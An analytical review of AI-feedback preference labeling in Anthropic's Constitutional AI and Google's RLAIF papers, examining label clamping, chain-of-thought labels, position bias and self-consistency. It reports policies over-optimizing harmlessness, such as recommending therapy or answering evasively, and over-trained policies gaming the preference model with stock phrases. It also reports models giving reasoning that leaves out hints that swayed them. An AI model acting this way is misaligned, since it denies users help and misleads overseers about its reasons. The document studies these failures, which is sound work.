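Clamping may also have shifted the balance between harmlessness and helpfulness, though this is an inference from the loss function that Bai and colleagues don't discuss. Their preference model also learned from human helpfulness labels, but they describe clamping only for the reasoned AI labels. The human labels were presumably hard (0 or 1), as in Anthropic's earlier work.

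When two responses have equal scores, a hard label pushes them apart with a slope of 0.5, and a clamped label with a slope of only 0.1. Multiplying each slope by the number of labels gives a rough measure of how hard each dataset pushes at the start of training:

- unclamped harmlessness labels: 182,831 × 0.5, or about 91,400;
- clamped harmlessness labels: 182,831 × 0.1, or about 18,300;
- human helpfulness labels: 135,296 × 0.5, or about 67,600.

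Clamping would reduce harmlessness's share of the total push from 57% to 21%. These figures are approximate because Anthropic first pretrains its preference models on comparisons from websites such as Reddit and StackExchange, so the scores are not equal when training on these labels begins.

The imbalance continues later in training. If crowdworkers favor one kind of helpful response in 75% of similar pairs, the best score gap for those pairs is 1.10. With clamped labels, the best gap for a harmlessness preference is at most 0.41, however consistent the labeler is. When one response is more helpful and the other more harmless, clamping may therefore give the more helpful response the higher score, even if training on unclamped labels would have favored the more harmless one.

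Anthropic had reason to welcome such a shift. It had concluded in its human-feedback paper that the policies that kept recommending therapy had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness. It partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. Clamping could have corrected the balance in a similar way.

An experiment in the same paper suggests that the effect might be small. The team multiplied the harmlessness part of the loss by factors of up to 10. At a factor of 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a preference model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. A large preference model's choices apparently depend little on how training weights helpfulness and harmlessness. However, accuracy measures only which response scores higher, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the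 gap between the scores.

A cleaner test would leave the reasoned labels unclamped and multiply their loss by one-fifth. This would keep the reduced weight of harmlessness but remove the pull toward a tie. If the assistant then behaved as well as the one trained on clamped labels, the reduced weight would be enough to explain the improvement. If it still gave extreme responses, the limit on individual score gaps would be the more likely cause.

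## Anthropic's trained assistants, and its test of critiques before revisions

Anthropic trained one 52-billion-parameter assistant on preference labels made without chain-of-thought reasoning and another on labels made with reasoning and then clamped. Crowdworkers found the second slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. Bai and colleagues also tested reasoning in the first stage of Constitutional AI, where a model can critique its own response before rewriting it. The critiques improved small models' rewrites but made no noticeable difference for large models.

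### How crowdworkers scored the assistants

Crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and chose the better of the two responses to each message. Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. The comparisons covered 24 snapshots, which are copies of the models saved at different points in training.

The team converted the results to Elo scores. If one model leads another by D points, the formula that Bai and colleagues use in the human-feedback paper predicts that workers will prefer it in this share of comparisons:

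1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of zero gives 50%. Only the difference between two scores has any meaning, so the zero point is arbitrary.

Anthropic told the workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, so the harmlessness score partly measures how well an assistant engages with a harmful request.

### How small is a slight difference?

Bai and colleagues show the scores in charts and describe both gaps between the two assistants in the text only as slight. The table below shows what gaps of various sizes would mean. Its last column gives the number of head-to-head comparisons needed for the lead to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

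| Elo lead | Share of comparisons won | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,800 |
| 25 | 53.6% | 780 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 200 |
| 120 | 66.6% | 36 |

If Anthropic spread the comparisons evenly, each snapshot was in about 680 harmlessness comparisons and 860 helpfulness comparisons in total. That is enough to detect a 50-point lead, probably not enough to detect a 25-point lead, and far too few to detect a 10-point one. The same gap across several snapshots would be stronger evidence. But two training runs can also differ by chance, and Bai and colleagues don't report repeating either run.

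*Toward Safer, More Helpful Models*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the paper, gives approximate scores for a wider comparison. The Constitutional AI assistant scores about 120 on harmlessness, and an assistant trained on human labels for both harmlessness and helpfulness scores about 0. Workers would therefore prefer the Constitutional AI assistant two-thirds of the time, according to the formula. The helpfulness scores are about 110 and 100 respectively, which would split workers' preferences almost evenly.

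The summary doesn't distinguish between direct and reasoned labels. However, Bai and colleagues describe their assistants as significantly more harmless than human-trained ones, and report a slight difference between their own two runs. Switching to the constitutional method apparently mattered much more than adding reasoning.

### What else differed between the two runs

Both runs started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same training prompts and reinforcement learning settings. The harmlessness labels, however, differed in several ways at once:

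| | Direct labels | Reasoned labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler | Pretrained model | Helpful RLHF model |
| Prompt format | Plain multiple-choice question | Dialogue |
| Solved examples | Answer only | Hand-written rationale and answer |
| Rationale before the answer | No | Yes |
| Type of label | Soft | Clamped to 40–60% |

Any of these differences could have changed the scores. To isolate the effect of reasoning, Anthropic would have needed a third run in which the RLHF model answered directly in the dialogue format, with its labels clamped to the same range.

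The assistant trained on clamped labels was the less helpful one, which is a little surprising because clamping should have shifted the balance toward helpfulness. But the other run used soft labels, which can push two scores apart even less. When two responses have equal scores, a soft label of 0.55 pushes only half as hard as a clamped label of 0.6. If many training pairs were two similar refusals, most of the direct labels may have been close to 0.5. The reasoned labels would then have given harmlessness more weight overall, even after clamping.

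An assistant that becomes more harmless and less helpful has not clearly improved. Anthropic might have produced the same shift with direct labels by using more red-team prompts. A better test would compare the assistants' harmlessness at the same level of helpfulness. Bai and colleagues plot the two scores against each other for every run, but they conclude in writing only that AI-labeled assistants are less harmful than human-labeled ones at a given level of helpfulness. They nevertheless write in the abstract that reasoning can improve performance as judged by humans. For the finished assistants, their results support at most a small shift from helpfulness toward harmlessness.

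The team also trained a model to predict how harmful crowdworkers would rate a conversation, on a scale from 0 to 4, and applied it to 256 responses to each of 64 hand-picked red-team prompts. Both assistants became steadily less harmful by this measure during training, but Bai and colleagues don't rank one above the other. They also warn that workers may have used the scale differently from one another.

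### Harsh replies and stock phrases

Too much reinforcement learning made RL-CAI policies worse. Some became overly harsh in response to harmful prompts, while others added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most responses. In one example, a user asks whether white people are superior to other races, and the policy correctly answers no, but then assures the user of their worth and offers to listen if they want to talk more.

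Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. A kind phrase may deserve a slightly higher score in a conversation with someone in distress, but if the preference model rewards the phrase everywhere, the policy learns to use it everywhere. The user with the missing yoghurt would then be told she is valued before getting any advice about her flatmate.

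The paper reports this over-training for RL-CAI in general but doesn't compare it between the two final runs, so it doesn't show whether chain-of-thought labels made it better or worse. The team's remedies included rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory responses, which could help with either kind of label.

Over-training also complicates the Elo comparison. If one run deteriorates earlier than the other, the gap between their scores depends on which stage of training the workers compare.

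Anthropic could measure the difference by adapting an experiment from the human-feedback paper. Bai and colleagues split their human labels in half, trained a preference model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two models. The models' scores for the policy agreed fairly well up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting that model's quirks. For a similar test, Anthropic could train one preference model on direct labels and another on reasoned labels, then train a policy against each to see which model is exploited sooner.

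### Critiques before revisions

The test of critiques has fewer confounds. A helpful RLHF model responded to a red-team prompt, then either critiqued its response before revising it or revised it directly. The same 52-billion-parameter preference model, trained on human harmlessness labels, scored the revisions from models of every size.

Small models' revisions were more harmless when the models wrote critiques first. For large models, Bai and colleagues write in the main text that critiques made no noticeable difference, but in the chart's caption they describe critiqued revisions as always slightly better. In their list of contributions, they write only that critiques improve harmlessness, leaving out how much the benefit depends on model size.

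On the 438 comparisons, by contrast, reasoning had helped the larger models. The difference between the tasks may explain this. A revision request already includes the instruction to remove anything harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. A large model may be able to follow it in one step, while a small one may benefit from first identifying the specific fault in writing. Choosing between two responses requires weighing them against each other, and a small model may not write a rationale good enough to help.

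Preference model scores are an imperfect measure of quality. Bai and colleagues caution that the scores become less calibrated at higher values, and revisions by large models may well fall in that range. The human labels used to train the preference model also tended to favor evasive responses. The test covered only the revisions, and all the assistants in the main results were trained on critiqued revisions, so the effect of skipping the critiques on a finished assistant is unknown.

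### What the critiques got wrong

The team read samples from its largest model and found that the critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally more harmless than the original responses.

The paper's appendix contains an example with four rounds of critique and revision. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the model suggests pocketing small items when the store is busy. The first critique correctly objects to this practical advice on committing a crime. The first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks. After that, little remains to fix:

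- The second critique describes the response as perfect, but the model still rewords it slightly.
- The third faults the response for not mentioning that theft is illegal, although it does. The revision adds a plea not to commit a crime.
- The fourth worries that talk of illegality is too intense for young children, although no child appears in the conversation. The revision no longer mentions the law.

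The first revision removed nearly all the harm. The later critiques mostly changed the tone, and the last one led the model to delete a correct and relevant statement about the law. Someone reading only the final response would not know why the model deleted it, but could find a likely explanation in the critique.

### The claim that reasoning makes decisions legible

Bai and colleagues kept critiques in their main method because the critiques might make the model's reasoning more transparent. They likewise hoped that having the model reason before labeling preferences would make AI decisions explicit during training. In an April 2023 policy memo, Anthropic argued that natural language also lets users and regulators "peek into the 'black box'" by making a model's objectives and reasoning explicit.

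The objectives are easy to read because the constitution consists of a few short principles, but these principles guide direct labels too. Reasoning adds a rationale for each comparison, which comes to 182,831 rationales for the harmlessness labels. Bai and colleagues criticize large sets of human labels because nobody can summarize their collective effect, and this many rationales would be similarly hard to summarize. An auditor could read a sample or search for every rationale that mentions politeness, but this would help explain the labels only if the rationales reflect how the labeler actually chose.

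Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches the process that produced the answer. A faithful explanation can still be inaccurate. The fourth shoplifting critique referred to a nonexistent audience of children, yet it seems to have caused the change that followed. A rationale can also be accurate but unfaithful, as when a labeler always prefers the second response but justifies its choice with a true warning that hot sauce could trigger an allergy.

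### Explanations that leave out a hint

Researchers commonly test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and looking for cases where the model switches to A. If the model's written reasoning doesn't mention the professor, they count the reasoning as unfaithful. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models frequently follow such hints without mentioning them, as Du, Hoyle and colleagues recount in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026).

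Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reproduced this result but disagreed with the usual interpretation. They tested three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and at least 80% of the explanations for switched answers left out the hint. They argue that a short text can't include everything that influenced an answer, so an explanation may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

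To test this, they took explanations that didn't mention the hint and replaced them with three dots. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting about 60% did, so the explanations had evidently affected those answers. Zaman and Srivastava also found that part of a hint's influence can pass through an explanation that doesn't mention it.

They then sampled 128 explanations per question to see whether any mentioned the hint. With the professor's opinion as the hint, one model had almost a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for two other hints, which suggested an answer through metadata or through black squares next to one of the options.

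These results give good reason not to dismiss every explanation that omits a hint. They are less reassuring for someone auditing Anthropic's labels, because Anthropic's labeler wrote only one rationale per comparison. The labeler's likely biases, such as favoring longer responses or option (B), are also more like the black squares than the professor's opinion, because the prompt doesn't state them in words. If the labeler treats them the same way, they might not appear even in a large number of rationales.

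### Which steps change the answer

Du and colleagues tested whether readers can tell from the text which steps of a model's reasoning matter. They cut the reasoning off after each step, had the model continue from there 50 times, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, two steps looked like similar checks for mistakes. One had no effect on the probability of the final answer, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%.

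The team then asked other language models to identify the important steps from the text alone. The best model beat chance, but scored only about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Models trained for the task reached about half of that maximum on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10–20% on solutions with correct ones. A convincing step in a correct solution may therefore have had little to do with why the solution succeeded.

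Most of these tests used math problems, but one experiment is closer to judging harm. Du and colleagues gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model 100 personal stories whose writers were, by strong community consensus, in the wrong. They then added a cue suggesting the opposite. The share of answers that agreed with the cue rose from 37% to 95%, while the share of responses with at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the answer fell from 58% to 15%. With the cue present, the model had usually settled on an answer before it began to reason.

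A labeler with a strong initial preference could likewise write a rationale that doesn't affect its choice. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in larger models or in comparisons of two responses. Du and colleagues also point out that a step can be logically necessary without changing the probability, because the model would have written an equivalent step anyway.

Readers can still catch factual errors in a rationale without knowing what caused the label. Anthropic's team noticed the bad critiques by reading them. Detecting a labeler's preference for option (B) requires a different check, such as swapping the two responses and seeing whether the choice changes.

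## Google's comparison of eleven labeling prompts

Unlike Anthropic, Google used the same model, PaLM 2, to label responses with and without reasoning. The model labeled the same pairs of responses with eleven prompts. Four pairs of prompts differed mainly in whether the model wrote a rationale before labeling. With short instructions and no solved examples, reasoning raised agreement with human labels by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points on every task. With detailed instructions and two examples, it lowered agreement on harmlessness by 2.4 points.

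### The prompts and the measure

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) first tested the prompts on summaries of Reddit posts, and the 2024 version of their paper, *RLAIF*, added helpful and harmless dialogue. They used roughly 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task that people had already labeled. The 2,851 summary pairs come from an OpenAI dataset, and Google kept only pairs on which the annotator had been fairly confident. The dialogue pairs come from Anthropic's crowdworkers.

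Google measures labeler alignment, the share of pairs in which the AI label picks the same response as the human label. It first rounds the AI's soft label to 0 or 1, so labels of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same. The comparison can show whether reasoning changes the choice, but not whether it makes the probabilities better or worse.

Each prompt combines three settings:

- The preamble is either Base or Detailed. For summaries, Base just asks an "expert summary rater" which summary is better. Detailed defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, closely following OpenAI's instructions to its human annotators.
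- The prompt contains zero, one, two or eight solved examples.
- The labeler either answers at once or writes a rationale first.

The labeler writes its rationale by always choosing the most probable next token, so each prompt produces one fixed rationale. With the Detailed preamble and no examples, rationales for summaries averaged only 61 tokens, or a few short sentences. Lee and colleagues estimated that such a label would cost about six cents at GPT-4's prices, including less than one cent for the rationales. A human label would cost about 67 cents.

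### How averaging over both orders softens labels

Google averaged the labeler's preferences over both orders of each summary pair, which matters because the order sometimes changes the labeler's choice. With the Detailed reasoning prompt, PaLM 2 L, the largest labeler tested, chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs. In 94% of those cases, it chose the first position.

Suppose each rationale ends in a firm choice and leaves the chosen summary with a probability of 0.98. If the labeler picks summary A in both orders, the average is 0.98. If it picks the first summary both times, A gets 0.98 when it comes first and 0.02 when it comes second:

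(0.98 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.50

The result is a label that indicates a tie, even though both answers were confident. Averaging softens the labels of pairs whose outcome depends on the order and leaves the others close to 0 or 1. Anthropic's clamp moves all confident labels to 0.4 or 0.6, whether or not swapping the order would change the choice.

The labels that stay near 0 or 1 can still be overconfident. Labeler alignment with this prompt was 78.0%. If the labeler matched the human choice on half of the 18% of pairs where its preference depended on response order, it matched on (0.78 − 0.18 × 0.5) / 0.82, or 84%, of the other pairs. Labels of 0.98 on those other pairs would overstate agreement by 0.14.

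The same calculation gives a rough idea of why smaller labelers did worse:

| Labeler | Same position chosen both times | Labeler alignment | Implied alignment on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 18% | 78.0% | 84% |
| PaLM 2 S | 21% | 73.8% | 80% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 56% | 62.7% | 79% |

The two smaller models favored the second position. On pairs where order made no difference, XS would be only about five points behind L, so position bias could account for most of the 15-point gap between them. Lee and colleagues also suggest that position bias contributed to the gap. The last column depends on the assumption that order-dependent choices are no better than chance, which may be too pessimistic. If a model assigns the first position a probability of 0.98 in one order and 0.70 in the other, the average still favors one summary, which may be the right one.

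Lee and colleagues measured position bias only with this reasoning prompt. A rationale might reduce the bias by making the labeler consider both summaries, or increase it by letting the labeler commit early to the first one. Measuring how often the labeler chooses the same position when it labels directly would show which effect is stronger.

### Results for all eleven prompts

The table gives labeler alignment in percent. Google ran the prompt with eight examples only on summaries.

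| Preamble | Examples | Reasoning | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | No | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Base | 1 | No | 76.0 | 67.1 | 71.7 |
| Base | 2 | No | 75.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Base | 0 | Yes | 77.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Detailed | 0 | No | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Detailed | 1 | No | 76.2 | 67.6 | 71.5 |
| Detailed | 2 | No | 76.3 | 67.3 | 71.6 |
| Detailed | 8 | No | 69.8 | – | – |
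| Detailed | 0 | Yes | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Detailed | 1 | Yes | 77.4 | 67.4 | 69.9 |
| Detailed | 2 | Yes | 76.8 | 67.4 | 69.2 |

Subtracting each direct result from the reasoned result with the same preamble and number of examples gives the effect of reasoning in percentage points:

| Preamble and examples | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, none | +1.4 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
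| Detailed, none | +0.6 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Detailed, one | +1.2 | −0.2 | −1.6 |
| Detailed, two | +0.5 | +0.1 | −2.4 |
| Average | +0.9 | +0.4 | −0.7 |

The best prompts for summaries and helpfulness include reasoning, but the best prompt for harmlessness has two examples and no reasoning. The harmlessness result doesn't depend on a single prompt. All four prompts with one or two examples and no reasoning score between 71.5% and 72.1%, while the four with reasoning score between 69.2% and 70.6%. Google didn't test reasoning with both the Base preamble and examples, so there is no version of the best harmlessness prompt with reasoning to compare it to. In the closest comparison, which uses the Detailed preamble and two examples, reasoning lowered the score the most.

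In the introduction to the 2024 version, Lee and colleagues write that reasoning "consistently improves alignment", and they repeat the claim in the slides they presented at ICML, a machine learning conference. In their results section, however, they report consistent gains for summaries but gains for dialogue only with the Base preamble. The first version, from 2023, covered only summaries and credited both detailed instructions and reasoning with improving alignment. That was accurate for summaries, where all four differences are positive, but the broader 2024 claim doesn't fit the harmlessness results.

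### Which differences are larger than chance

As in Anthropic's test, only the pairs on which the direct and reasoned choices differ affect the gain. If they differ on a share D of n pairs, and the gain is small, its standard error is about

√(D / n)

Suppose the choices differ on 10% of 3,000 pairs, or 300. A gain of 1.2 points means 36 more matches with the human labels, for instance because reasoning corrects 168 choices and spoils 132. The standard error is √(0.10 / 3,000), or 0.58 points, so the gain is about twice its standard error. Lee and colleagues don't give the actual disagreement rates, but the calculation is easy to repeat for others:

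| Share of pairs where the choices differ | Standard error in points | Difference equal to two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 15% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The three gains with the Base preamble are all at or just above two standard errors at a rate of 10%, but would all fall below two at 20%. The differences for helpfulness with the Detailed preamble are too small to distinguish from zero at any of these rates. The loss of 2.4 points on harmlessness is about three standard errors even at 20%.

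One of the twelve comparisons might cross the threshold by chance. Chance is less likely to explain why the effect on harmlessness shifts from +1.2 points with the Base preamble and no examples to −2.4 points with the Detailed preamble and two examples. If the errors in the two effects are independent, the standard error of this 3.6-point gap is about 0.8 points at a 10% disagreement rate and 1.2 points at 20%, so the gap is at least three standard errors at either rate.

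These figures cover only the uncertainty from which pairs Google sampled. The wording of the prompt adds uncertainty that more pairs would not remove. Google reports one wording of each kind of request, and another wording of the request for a rationale might have produced a gain of half a point, or of two points.

### What the human labels can reveal

Lee and colleagues compare their best result on summaries, 78.0%, with human agreement of 73–77% on the same dataset, and conclude that the AI labeler does rather well. The human range comes from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). On one set of comparisons, hired labelers chose the same summary as researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers chose the same summary as each other 73% of the time (±4 points).

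The comparison favors the AI labeler because Google tested it on pairs where the human annotator had been fairly confident, while OpenAI excluded only the pairs on which someone was indifferent. Agreement between OpenAI's researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, so a somewhat easier test set could explain a lead of a few points.

Nor is human agreement an upper limit for a labeler. Suppose two annotators each give the majority's answer with probability a, independently of each other. They agree when both give it or neither does:

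a² + (1 − a)² = 0.73

This gives a = 0.84. A labeler that always gave the majority's answer would match 84% of individual labels, compared with 73% agreement between people. OpenAI saw a similar effect when it took the most common choice of three labelers, which raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

Noisy human labels also hide part of any improvement. If the AI labeler gives the majority's answer with probability b, it matches an individual human label with probability

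ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Each extra point in b raises this by 2a − 1, or 0.68 points. The measured gain of 1.4 points on summaries would then correspond to a gain of about 2.1 points against the majority's answer. Noise could make a harmful effect look smaller in the same way. The 2.1 figure is rough because the model treats all pairs as equally hard and Google's confidence filter should have removed some of the noise.

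The labeling prompts can also be compared with Google's preference models, which were trained on human labels. These models predicted human labels on held-out pairs with 79.3% accuracy for summaries, 76.0% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. The best labeling prompts reached 78.0%, 69.1% and 72.1%, though on different pairs. PaLM 2 matched human choices about as well as the trained models did on summaries and harmlessness, but was about seven points behind on helpfulness. Reasoning had the most room to improve the helpfulness labels, but it made almost no difference to them with the Detailed preamble.

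OpenAI's researchers found a much larger effect from giving reasons out loud. Their agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed comparisons with each other. Some of that increase may come from persuasion rather than better judgment. A labeler that writes a rationale alone also doesn't hear from someone who noticed something different.

### Why the gain may be larger with short instructions

On summaries, reasoning helped by 1.4 points with the Base preamble but only 0.6 with the Detailed one. The request for a rationale may explain part of the difference, because it includes the instruction to "consider the coherence, accuracy, coverage, and overall quality" of each summary. The Detailed preamble already defines these four criteria, while the Base preamble leaves them out.

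If Google attached the same request to the Base preamble, the reasoned prompt included the criteria as well as the instruction to reason, so some of the 1.4-point gain could come from the criteria. This is plausible because switching from Base to Detailed raised alignment by 1.3 points without any rationale. Together, the Detailed preamble and the reasoning request added 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 they would have added if their effects didn't overlap. Testing a direct prompt that listed the four criteria in one line would show how much of the gain comes from the reasoning itself.

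This explanation fits the helpfulness results less well. The Base preamble for that task already specifies the "most helpful and honest response", and the request for a rationale uses the same two criteria, yet reasoning still added 1.3 points.

The rationales may also limit how much reasoning helps. Lee and colleagues print one for a post by someone who fears losing his long-distance girlfriend once she starts college. It opens with "Summary 2 is better" and then gives reasons. The labeler has therefore made its choice before writing any analysis, as in the control where Wei and colleagues saw no benefit from reasoning.

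One of the reasons given against Summary 1 is also wrong. According to the rationale, Summary 1 says that the girlfriend has graduated from college, but the summary mentions a "lack of college graduation". Summary 2 may still be the right choice, since it explains the writer's worry more clearly.

If many rationales open with a verdict, they would mostly repeat the choice the labeler would have made without reasoning. The final probability would move toward 0 or 1, as with Anthropic's labeler, but alignment would barely change. The small gains with the Detailed preamble are consistent with this, though a few printed examples can't show how common the pattern is. Google's helpfulness prompt guards against it by instructing the labeler to discuss each response before explaining which is better. A simple test would be to compare verdict-first and verdict-last rationales on the same task.

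### Do examples interfere with reasoning?

The rationale has a different form in the summary prompts with examples, where the example scores each summary separately for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, with a sentence explaining each score. The labeler copies this format. For the post about the girlfriend, it gives Summary 1 scores of 7, 8, 7 and 7, and Summary 2 scores of 9 on all four.

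The scores come before the choice, which should make the reasoning more likely to influence it. But alignment fell from 78.0% with no examples to 77.4% with one and 76.8% with two. In the 2023 version, Lee and colleagues suggest that the labeler may write more useful rationales without examples to follow. Scoring the summaries one at a time could also lower alignment, because two summaries can get the same scores even when a direct comparison would show a clear difference.

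The results for direct labels cast doubt on this explanation. On summaries, two examples lowered alignment by 1.2 points for reasoned labels and 1.1 points for direct labels. Eight examples lowered alignment for direct labels by 7.6 points, even though they all fit in the labeler's context. Examples therefore seem to hurt alignment on this task with or without rationales, so bad rationales aren't needed to explain the decline.

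On harmlessness, examples and reasoning do interact. With the Detailed preamble and no examples, direct and reasoned labels both score 70.1%. Adding two examples raises the direct labels by 1.5 points and lowers the reasoned labels by 0.9, which accounts for the 2.4-point loss. Most of the loss therefore comes from the improvement in the direct labels.

Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred evasive answers, a standard that may be easier to pick up from examples than to reason out. In one of Google's two examples, a user asks how to embezzle money, and the less harmful response is a vague reply that "that's not how it works". A labeler that answers directly can follow this pattern, but one that reasons first may consider other things, such as whether the reply is honest or useful, and disagree with the crowdworkers more often. Its labels would then match the human data less well without necessarily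 being worse.

### A prompt that asks for the more harmful response

The wording of the harmlessness prompt is another possible explanation. The direct prompt with two examples includes the instruction to choose "the most harmful response", but it ends with "Preferred Response=". For the yoghurt pair, the correct answer is the number of the hot sauce response, so Google then has to reverse the probabilities. If the labeler gives the hot sauce response a probability of 0.9, the preference labels are 0.1 for that response and 0.9 for the frank talk.

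The prompt's examples show that "preferred" means the more harmful response, though a first-time reader could easily take it to mean the better one. For the question about embezzlement, the answer is the response that explains how to do it. For a question about installing ransomware, the answer is the response that suggests taking control of the victim's computer.

This may be why examples helped on harmlessness but not on the other two tasks. A labeler that matches 72.1% of human labels would match only 27.9% if it reversed every answer. Even rare reversals would be enough to explain the difference, since reversing 6% of the answers would lower alignment to about 69.4%, which is what the Base preamble scored without examples.

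Writing a rationale gives the labeler another chance to make the same mistake. The labeler might explain that the frank talk is safer, conclude that it is the better response, and then put its number after "Preferred Response=", giving a reversed label despite sound reasoning. If Google's prompts that asked for reasoning had the same ending, reversing about 6% more labels than with direct labeling would account for the whole 2.4-point loss.

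However, solved examples with rationales should also have taught the labeler how to use the answer line, yet labels given after reasoning got worse as Google added such examples. Confusion about the answer line is therefore at most part of the explanation. Google could test this by checking whether each rationale's conclusion matches the answer that follows it, or by asking for the less harmful response and seeing whether the loss disappears.

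### The labels behind the 88% harmless rate

Google trained its harmless policy on labels from the best harmlessness prompt, which had two examples and no reasoning. Human evaluators, judging each response separately, rated 88% of the policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for a policy trained on human labels and 64% for the model both policies started from. Adjusting for response length changes these figures to 91%, 78% and 64%.

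This was the only task on which AI labels clearly beat human labels, and the AI labeler did not use chain-of-thought reasoning for it. Google did not train a policy on harmlessness labels produced with chain-of-thought reasoning, so such a policy might have scored higher or lower than 88%.

Labels that match human choices less often can still produce a more harmless policy. The preference model trained on AI labels matched 69.7% of held-out human choices on harmlessness, against 72.1% for the one trained on human labels, yet it produced the more harmless policy. A 2.4-point loss in alignment from reasoning is the same size as that gap. It means only that the labels agreed less often with Anthropic's crowdworkers, whose choices were an imperfect guide to which responses the evaluators would call harmless.

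For helpfulness, Google did use labels produced after chain-of-thought reasoning, with the Base preamble and no examples. Evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 63% of the time, and preferred the policy trained on human labels to the same starting model 64% of the time. Google didn't train a helpfulness policy on labels produced without reasoning, so we don't know how much the extra 1.3 points of alignment contributed.

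## Google's tests of repeated sampling and of the trained summarizer

The best labeling prompt for summaries reached 78.0% alignment with one rationale for each order of the two summaries. Averaging over 4 or 16 rationales lowered alignment. Lee and colleagues also trained one summarizer on labels from their most basic prompt and another on labels from the best prompt. People preferred the second summarizer's summaries 59% of the time.

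### Sixteen rationales instead of one

Self-consistency means sampling several rationales from a model and combining their answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) found that this significantly improved accuracy on arithmetic and commonsense questions and also improved calibration. Most of the accuracy gain came from the first five or ten samples. Google therefore had good reason to expect that self-consistency would improve its AI preference labels.

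With the labeler's usual greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token), all 16 attempts would produce the same rationale. To get different rationales, Google raised the temperature. At temperature T, the labeler picks a token with a chance proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the token's probability at temperature 1. For example, if three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at temperature 1, their probabilities at 0.3 are about 0.91, 0.09 and 0.002. At temperature 0, the labeler always picks the first token.

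After each rationale, the code reads the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before, and then averages them over all the rationales and both orders. The table shows the results for summaries:

| Rationales per order | Temperature | Labeler alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

Results with four rationales were within 0.4 points of those with 16. The 2023 version of the paper tested only temperature 1, and Lee and colleagues suggested that a lower temperature might work better. A lower temperature did improve the results, but sampling several rationales never worked as well as using one greedily decoded rationale.

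The loss at temperature 1 is too large to be chance. It is about 148 fewer matches on 2,851 pairs. Even if the two methods chose differently on 20% of pairs, that would be six standard errors. The loss at temperature 0.3 would be about two standard errors under the same assumption.

Averaging also makes AI labels more expensive. Google estimated a cost of six cents per label at GPT-4 prices. At the same prices, a label that used 16 rationales per order would cost about 91 cents, more than the 67 cents for a human label. It would cost about 17 cents if the provider charged for each prompt only once.

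### Why averaging didn't cancel the errors

Lee and colleagues suspect that a higher temperature produces worse rationales. The results fit this explanation well, since a straight line through the four results for 16 rationales reaches 77.6% at temperature 0, close to the greedy result. Small chances of error at each token also add up over a rationale. If each token had a 0.5% chance of introducing a reasoning error, 26% of rationales of average length (61 tokens) would contain at least one.

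But worse rationales alone don't explain the loss in alignment, because averaging should cancel random errors. Suppose that for some pair of summaries, 30% of rationales go wrong and lead to a random choice, while the rest lead to the right one. A single rationale then leads to the right choice 85% of the time, and an average of 16 does so almost every time. The errors therefore probably favored the wrong summary consistently on many pairs, which would also explain why 16 rationales did no better than four. Lee and colleagues read samples of the rationales but found no common pattern that might explain the decline.

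Google also didn't test a single rationale at each of the higher temperatures, so the published results combine the effects of averaging and temperature. If one rationale at temperature 1 had an alignment of 70%, for example, the higher temperature would have lowered alignment by eight points and averaging would have raised it by almost three.

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, kept the temperature at 1 and varied the number of samples. Their judges scored four responses to each prompt from 1 to 10, and had to give the best response the highest score. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, averaging eight scores per response instead of using one raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%. Ties counted as mistakes, and their share fell from 20.4% to 4.5%, so breaking ties could account for the entire gain. Google's labeler gives probabilities rather than whole-number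 scores, so it produces few ties.

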